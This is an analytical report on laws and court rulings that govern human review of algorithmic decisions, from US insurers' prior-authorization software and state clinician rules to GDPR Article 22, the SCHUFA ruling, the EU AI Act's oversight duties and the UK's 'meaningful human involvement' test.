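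Appeals are more informative when more people make them. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to nursing facilities. According to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care, the data came from 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests, patients or providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

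| | Alleged in the nH Predict case | Nursing-facility admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Denials appealed | 0.2% | 18% |
| Appeals won | 90% | 95% |
| Lowest possible share of denials that were wrong | 0.18% | 17% |
| Highest possible share | 99.98% | 99% |

If each reversal corrected an error, the inspector general's figures imply that insurers wrongly denied at least 2% of all requests. AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the inspector general's similarly cautious conclusion that insurers had initially refused "some enrollees" necessary care.

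naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict, denied 14% of the requests it handled. Insurers' own teams denied 11% and other contractors 9%, according to LeadingAge, a trade group for providers of care to older people. But these were decisions about admission, so they do not test nH Predict's estimates of how long a patient should stay. naviHealth may also have received harder cases.

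UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Its first reviewers may have been wrong in nearly all of these cases, or the company may have given in to almost anyone who appealed, in which case coverage depended mainly on whether the patient appealed.

Insurers reverse denials less often for some types of care than for others. AHA, the hospitals' trade association, reports that they reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. The type of care with the lowest reversal rate was also the most expensive. KFF, a health policy organisation, puts the average traditional Medicare payment in 2023 at $16,000 for a nursing-facility stay, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term care hospital. Insurers may resist appeals more when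 more money is at stake, though three types of care are too few to be sure.

Appeals also give an insurer little financial reason to fix its software. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. For the nerve test, that would be about 890 of the 17,800 denials. Even if every appeal succeeded, Cigna would avoid paying about 95% of the denied claims. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in developing PxDx, described the logic to ProPublica as "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

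Cigna says the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and don't add to its own profits. But employers compare insurers partly on cost, so Cigna could still benefit from refusing claims. As in Michigan, an error can save money if nobody challenges it.

### California's clinician rule

California already required a clinician to make denials when it passed a law on algorithms. *California SB 1120* (2024) kept and extended that rule. An "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make the decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. The phrase "other software tool" should cover PxDx whether or not it counts as an algorithm.

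A doctor who signed a batch without opening the files would clearly break this rule. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, only deadlines for finishing one, such as 72 hours in an urgent case. An insurer that refuses a request must also give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. A medical director who signed 121,000 denials in two months could not have discussed many of them by phone.

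The law also requires insurers to periodically review the software's performance and outcomes, and to revise it "to maximize accuracy and reliability". State regulators can inspect the software and fine health plans that break the rules. The same law mandates a human in the loop, so lawmakers do not have to choose between requiring human review and regulating the software.

The law is much less exact about improving the software than about who signs denials. "Periodically" could mean every month or every five years, and the law doesn't specify how accurate the software must be or how to measure its accuracy. Nor does it require insurers to publish how often they deny claims or lose appeals. An insurer that checked its program only against its own list of accepted diagnoses could report excellent accuracy even if the list was wrong.

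The California Medical Association, a doctors' lobby with an interest in the result, sponsored the bill, known as the Physicians Make Decisions Act, according to the California State Senate. Crootof and colleagues warn about this self-interest, but here the patients' interests and the doctors' probably coincide, since treating doctors want insurers to pay for the care they order.

### What other lawmakers added

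Other states have since adopted similar rules. Arizona's HB 2175, Maryland's HB 820 and Texas's SB 815, all passed in 2025, differ mainly in what they require besides a human decision.

| | Human decision | Testing or improving the software | Audit | Reporting of denials | Minimum review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A clinician decides, using the patient's records | Periodic review and revision | State may inspect the software | No new duty to publish rates | None |
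| Arizona | A medical director reviews each denial and may not rely solely on another source's recommendation | None | No new power | None | None |
| Maryland | The software may not replace the clinician or deny care | Review at least every quarter | State may inspect the software | Insurers tell the state how many claims they deny and whether software was used | None |
| Texas | An automated system may not make a denial, even in part | None | Insurance commissioner may audit at any time | None | None |

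Arizona's law comes closest to the kind of policy Green criticises, because it regulates the doctor but not the algorithm. Maryland's comes closest to the institutional oversight he proposes, although it doesn't require insurers to prove that their software works before using it. Maryland's insurance regulator had told ProPublica in 2023 that doctors who merely approved the output of Cigna's software would find it hard to comply with the law then in force.

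Texas has the strictest ban on automated denials, but its law doesn't require an insurer to find out whether its program works well. A company could use a poor program to choose which requests a doctor sees. ProPublica reports that EviCore, a Cigna company that reviews requests for many insurers, has an AI-backed algorithm that some insiders call "the dial" because the company can adjust it in ways that lead to more denials.

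Suppose doctors deny 20% of the requests an insurer's program sends them. If it sends 200 out of 1,000, they deny 40. If the insurer changes the program's setting so that it sends 400, they may deny 80, even though a doctor has considered each one. A doctor looking at one request cannot see the setting, but an auditor could compare the results before and after a change.

A minimum review time would be simple to check but expensive. At five minutes each, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for more than 70 doctors. Doctors could leave a file open without reading it, so the rule would not guarantee careful decisions. It would still make mass denials of cheap tests less profitable, which may stop many of them.

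Federal law also largely prevents states from regulating the coverage decisions of Medicare Advantage plans and of employers that pay their workers' claims themselves, so SB 1120 probably would not have protected a patient in Lokken's position.

### Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare seldom requires approval before treatment, but it is now testing AI tools to review approval requests for a limited set of services, according to KFF. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in January 2026 in six states and is due to run for six years. Technology companies screen requests for services that Medicare considers vulnerable to waste or abuse, such as certain skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request does not meet Medicare's rules.

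Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse borderline requests. To counter this incentive, Medicare adjusts the payments for the quality of their work and audits their decisions. The pilot sets no minimum review time. Medicare must publish an evaluation, as for other pilots of this kind, but that requirement doesn't make each company publish its error rate before it starts.

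WISeR combines a human decision with checks on the companies' performance. Its success will depend partly on whether a company loses more by refusing necessary care than it gains from the saving. Doctors employed by the companies can approve a request, but Poland's advisers were also allowed to disagree, and their working conditions made them reluctant to do so.

### Evidence so far

No published study seems to have shown whether any of these rules has reduced wrongful denials or improved an insurer's software. Most of the rules are very recent, and Arizona's took effect only in July 2026. The inspector general's data come from June 2024, before SB 1120 took effect, and could serve as a baseline for later comparisons, but they would be of little use for judging the state laws because they cover Medicare Advantage.

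Some of the missing data should become available under a separate federal rule, which required Medicare Advantage insurers, starting in 2026, to publish yearly figures on approvals, denials and successful appeals. These totals will show which insurers often reverse their denials, but not which program or contractor was involved in a particular denial. The inspector general recommended collecting data on individual requests, but the agency that runs Medicare did not explicitly agree, according to Becker's.

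Even those records would omit errors that nobody appealed. To estimate *u*, a regulator could have independent doctors review a random sample of unappealed denials using the full medical records. It could also ask how long the original reviewer took. That information may already exist. According to ProPublica, Cigna tracks every minute its doctors spend on these decisions. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, said her bosses cared more about speed than about getting the decisions right.

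## European rules that turn on human involvement

California requires a clinician to make the decision before an insurer refuses care. The European Union's main rule on automated decisions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), instead restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. An organisation that adds a human reviewer may therefore escape the restriction, depending on what the word "solely" in Article 22 means.

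### What a reviewer changes under Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

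| | The machine decides alone | A person takes part |
|---|---|---|
| May the organisation do it? | Only under one of the exceptions | Yes, under the ordinary data protection rules |
| Can the person affected ask for a human to intervene? | Yes | Not under Article 22 |
| Must the organisation explain the logic? | Yes | Not clearly |
| Must the personal data be accurate? | Yes | Yes |

If a token reviewer is enough to remove a decision from the scope of Article 22, the person affected has fewer rights than someone whose case had no reviewer.

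Under guidance that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidance is not binding and sets no minimum time for a review. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) still consider the required level of involvement unclear, and they write that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a person really made a decision.

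The staff time an agency needs depends on how people are involved in its decisions. In a hypothetical example, an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year. Properly reviewing every case, at 15 minutes each, would take 25,000 hours. Approving each output after 10 seconds would take only about 280 hours. If the agency openly automated the decisions and 2% of people asked for a person to reconsider, at an hour each, it would need 2,000 hours.

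If regulators accept the 10-second review, it is the cheapest option and gives people the fewest rights. If they treat it as automation, the agency has to choose between the other two options, and the exceptions may not allow the cheaper one. A strict reading of "solely" therefore affects how agencies behave. The algorithm's accuracy matters to this comparison only because a bad algorithm may lead more people to complain.

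### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with part of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret, as Northpointe did with COMPAS. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

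On that view, OQ could not get a full explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA had not made a decision and the lender, which had, generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU went through the three conditions of Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The Court thought this word broad enough to include the result of a calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA had calculated the score automatically.
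3. The decision must affect the person significantly. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

A credit score is therefore itself a decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

The judges could rule without finding out what the lender's staff had done with OQ's application. SCHUFA's score would be an automated decision if low scores nearly always led to refusals, even if the bank employed a loan officer with full power to disagree. The ruling closes the simplest form of the gap, in which one company produces the score and another supplies a reviewer who follows it. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, points out that the ruling extends Article 22 to service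 providers that generate scores for others.

The ruling closes less of the gap in other cases. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, notes that the conclusion rests on the German court's factual finding about how banks used the scores. Someone challenging a different score would need similar evidence, which is mostly held by the companies that use the score. The Court also set no threshold for the share of cases a score must settle, so a score that settles 98% is clearly covered, but one that settles 70% may not be.

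Part of the Court's reasoning concerned the split between SCHUFA, which produced the score, and the lender, which used it. That split does not arise when an agency runs its own algorithm. But two weeks later Austria's highest administrative court considered much the same question about the employment service's algorithm, so the principle may also apply to agencies that both produce and use a score.

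The ruling did not make SCHUFA's scoring illegal, since the CJEU left the German court to decide whether a national law on scoring authorised it. The German court seriously doubted that it did, because the law regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

Another problem is that the test measures a score's influence, not its quality. Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 low scores. The first refuses 980 of the applicants, and the second refuses 600. The first lender's score probably counts as a decision, while the second's may not. Yet the first lender may be following a reliable score, and the second may be overriding a poor one. A company that sells a poor score could defend itself by pointing out how often its customers ignore the score. Regulating influential scores more strictly is reasonable because their mistakes do more damage, but the second lender may still have refused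 some of its 600 applicants because of a poor score.

Where the ruling applies, it can lead to better algorithms, because any national law that authorises this kind of scoring has to require sound statistical methods, the correction of inaccurate data and measures to minimise errors. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result, a right Eric Loomis did not have in Wisconsin. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

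### When courts and regulators examined the reviewer

Several drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Software had flagged suspicious activity, but Uber said that a specialist team then investigated and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. In March 2021 a district court accepted Uber's explanation and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

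The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that its employees played much more than a symbolic part in the decisions. Uber had not made clear how well qualified they were, and there was no sign that they had spoken to the drivers. The court thus expected Uber to prove that its review was real. This sensibly addresses the problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe, because only the company has the records.

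In 2021, Portugal's data protection authority examined a university's plan to use software that monitored students during online exams and rated how suspicious their behaviour was. A lecturer would decide whether to take action. The authority was concerned that lecturers had no clear criteria for interpreting the ratings and might therefore just follow them. Poland's employment advisers were in a similar position because their rules for changing a profile were unclear.

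Both authorities examined what the reviewer could do, which is better than only checking that a reviewer existed. But an organisation could satisfy them by reviewing cases more carefully without changing its software.

Italy's data protection authority went further in 2021, when it fined the delivery company Foodinho, part of Glovo, €2.6 million, partly because riders could not get a person to reconsider automated decisions about their work. It also ordered the company to check regularly that its algorithms' results were correct, so the rule on human involvement led a regulator to demand work on the algorithm itself. The first order was evidently not enough, because in November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million for further breaches, including automated decisions without the required safeguards.

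### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the algorithm as well as the reviewer. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in products such as medical devices and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

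Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Poland's advisers formally had the authority but lacked much of the competence, training and support.

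Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. The European Parliament had earlier warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, and that a human in the loop is not always a workable remedy. The final Act keeps the term "automation bias" but not this explanation.

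Awareness may not change much. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recruiters and bankers followed a discriminatory algorithm even after a warning about it.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Requiring separate checks is an improvement on Detroit's rules, which let the second examiner know which candidate the first one chose. The Act's preamble suggests that having the system log the two checks automatically could be enough.

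Even two separate checks might not have protected Robert Williams, because both reviewers would have relied on the same resemblance. EU and national lawmakers may also waive the two-person rule, if they consider it disproportionate, for police, border control and asylum authorities, whose mistakes are the most likely to get someone detained.

When police search recorded images, Article 26 also bars them from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. It does not require the other evidence to be independent of the match, and neither did the rule that Detroit's police cited after arresting Williams.

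### Who has to counter automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act gives this duty to the wrong company, or at least to only one of the two that should have it. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, both of which can encourage or discourage automation bias. The deployer controls the workload, the training and whether anyone holds the reviewer to account, yet only the provider's duty mentions the bias.

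They think courts could fill the gap by reading Articles 14 and 26 together, so that a deployer that has to supply competent and well-supported overseers would also have to make them aware of automation bias, as far as it can. This seems a fair reading, but Article 26 contains no such express duty, and a deployer facing a fine of up to €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover if higher, would probably contest it.

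Providers may try to comply with Article 14 by adding a notice that tells users about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier consider this inadequate because the article requires effective oversight. On their reading, a provider has to find out whether its measures work.

It is hard to prove that a reviewer has automation bias. A single wrong decision isn't enough, since careful people also make mistakes. Researchers usually detect the bias by experiment, but re-enacting a workplace for a court case would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on experts who examine working conditions and records, such as training materials or time stamps that show how long each decision took. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds suggests that time stamps can be very useful in extreme cases. They would be less useful for a reviewer who spent ten minutes on a file and still deferred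 to the machine.

An expert also needs to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues. The provider of a hiring system promises that it will select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The system invites four out of ten men and three out of ten women to interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised minimum. A reviewer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such ratios. With so few applicants, inviting one more woman would have removed the difference. If the reviewer approves the list, nobody can easily tell whether the approval was automation bias or a defensible judgement.

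The Act could also do harm by mentioning the tendency to accept wrong outputs but not the tendency to reject correct ones. A provider that wants to comply may therefore design its system to make users doubt it. Laux and Ruschemeier interpret the Act's focus as a preference for human autonomy, under which a false override matters less than wrongly following the machine. Under the break-even rule, however, a modest rise in false overrides of an accurate system could cancel out all the corrections.

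They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. The best evidence would come from testing each oversight arrangement. They doubt that European standards bodies will require such expensive testing for every high-risk system, and suggest an expert checklist instead. A checklist would be better than a notice, but it would not provide the evidence that Green wants before an agency uses people and an algorithm together.

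Meeting both articles would not exempt an organisation from Article 22 of the GDPR either. Laux and Ruschemeier think that if an algorithm's output still decided nearly every case, it could count as an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling, even if the reviewers were well trained and fully aware of automation bias.

### Systems that only "support" a decision

Article 6(3) of the AI Act makes an exception for systems that have a listed purpose but pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exception covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare material for a later assessment. The preamble gives the example of software that checks afterwards whether a teacher departed from their usual grading pattern.

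Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can give a merely supportive system far more influence than its provider intended. The provider assesses the system itself before selling it, without needing a regulator's approval. If the provider concludes that the system is exempt, Article 14 does not apply, so nobody has to guard against the bias that might have shown the assessment to be wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to consider automation bias before claiming the exception.

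The accuracy and data duties for high-risk systems also no longer apply, so a provider could argue that its software needs less testing because a person makes the decision. The EDPS warned about this problem.

However, a system that profiles people is always high-risk if it has a listed purpose. Profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's behaviour, health or performance at work. If EU courts had to classify COMPAS or Allegheny County's tool, they would almost certainly call the scores profiling. The exception therefore does not cover most of the systems that Green's critics and supporters argue about. Laux and Ruschemeier's objection thus matters mainly for tools that handle documents or check decisions without rating the people concerned.

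### Duties to improve the algorithm

Human oversight is only one of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which is the strongest reply to the criticism that the Act relies on reviewers.

| Article | Duty | Earlier problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Remove or reduce foreseeable risks through design before relying on other controls | Watson's providers expected oncologists to catch its errors |
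| 10, data | Use relevant and representative data, and look for bias | IBM trained Watson on a few invented patients |
| 15, accuracy | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions | Hospitals found Epic's sepsis model less accurate than Epic had reported |
| 72, monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Allegheny's tool showed some wrong scores for about 17 months |
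| 20, correction | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | More than 100 organisations kept the first version of Epic's model |

Article 9 is the most relevant to entrenchment. A provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and may then use controls such as human oversight for the risks that remain. A provider breaks this rule if it leaves a fixable fault in place because a reviewer will probably catch it. In the earlier calculation of when a repair is worth buying, a fine would add to the cost of leaving the fault alone.

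These duties come closer to Green's institutional oversight than any of the American laws on insurers do, but they leave out some of it. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, and a provider and a job seeker could interpret "appropriate" very differently. For most of the listed purposes, providers check their own compliance. The public has no vote on whether an agency should use the system, and no article clearly requires providers to test the reviewers and the algorithm together.

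Some of the worst systems in the American cases might not count as AI under the AI Act. Its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which probably describes Michigan's logic trees and Cigna's lists of codes. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that even SCHUFA's scoring system qualifies. Article 22 of the GDPR is not limited to AI, so it would have covered Michigan's automatic fraud findings, although a law authorising them could have provided an exception.

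### The law in late 2026

Article 14 and the other high-risk duties did not yet apply in late 2026. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, when the technical standards were behind schedule. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the law's adoption to 29 June. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for products.

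Nobody can therefore say yet whether Article 14 leads to effective review or Article 9 leads to repairs. The Act's transitional rules could discourage repairs for a time. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The supplier of an old, faulty system may prefer small fixes to a redesign that would make it subject to the whole Act. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption, but only from August 2030.

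The Commission also proposed to change Article 22 of the GDPR so that an organisation could treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could make the same decision. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

EDRi's concern is reasonable, because more organisations would probably fully automate their decisions. But the proposal might also have reduced the number of token reviewers. At present, a bank that could employ a loan officer may struggle to show that automation is necessary, so it has a reason to employ one who does very little. If it could automate openly, its customers would at least have the right to an explanation and to ask for a person.

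The member states seem to have dropped the proposed change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found it missing from an early compromise text in March. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their position on the data protection proposals on 21 October, and press summaries of that position do not list any change to the article. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two sides agree on a new law, Article 22 stays as it was when the CJEU interpreted it.

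### The British test of "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

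The Act puts into law what European regulators had only recommended. An official who approves every output after 10 seconds would probably fail its test. The reference to profiling also helps, because a reviewer who sees only a score can add very little. The Act does not specify a review time or require an agency to show that its reviewers catch errors.

The same Act relaxes the rules for decisions that fail the test. British organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

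In the earlier example, the British agency could therefore choose open automation at 2,000 hours without needing a contract, a special law or consent. It has less to gain from a token reviewer than an EU agency, which might otherwise have to stop using the algorithm. The 10-second review would still take less time if nobody challenged it. People who never contest a decision also get little from the new safeguards.

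The Act also lets a minister make regulations on which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. A minister could use this power to set a proper standard for reviews, or to count a 10-second review as meaningful.
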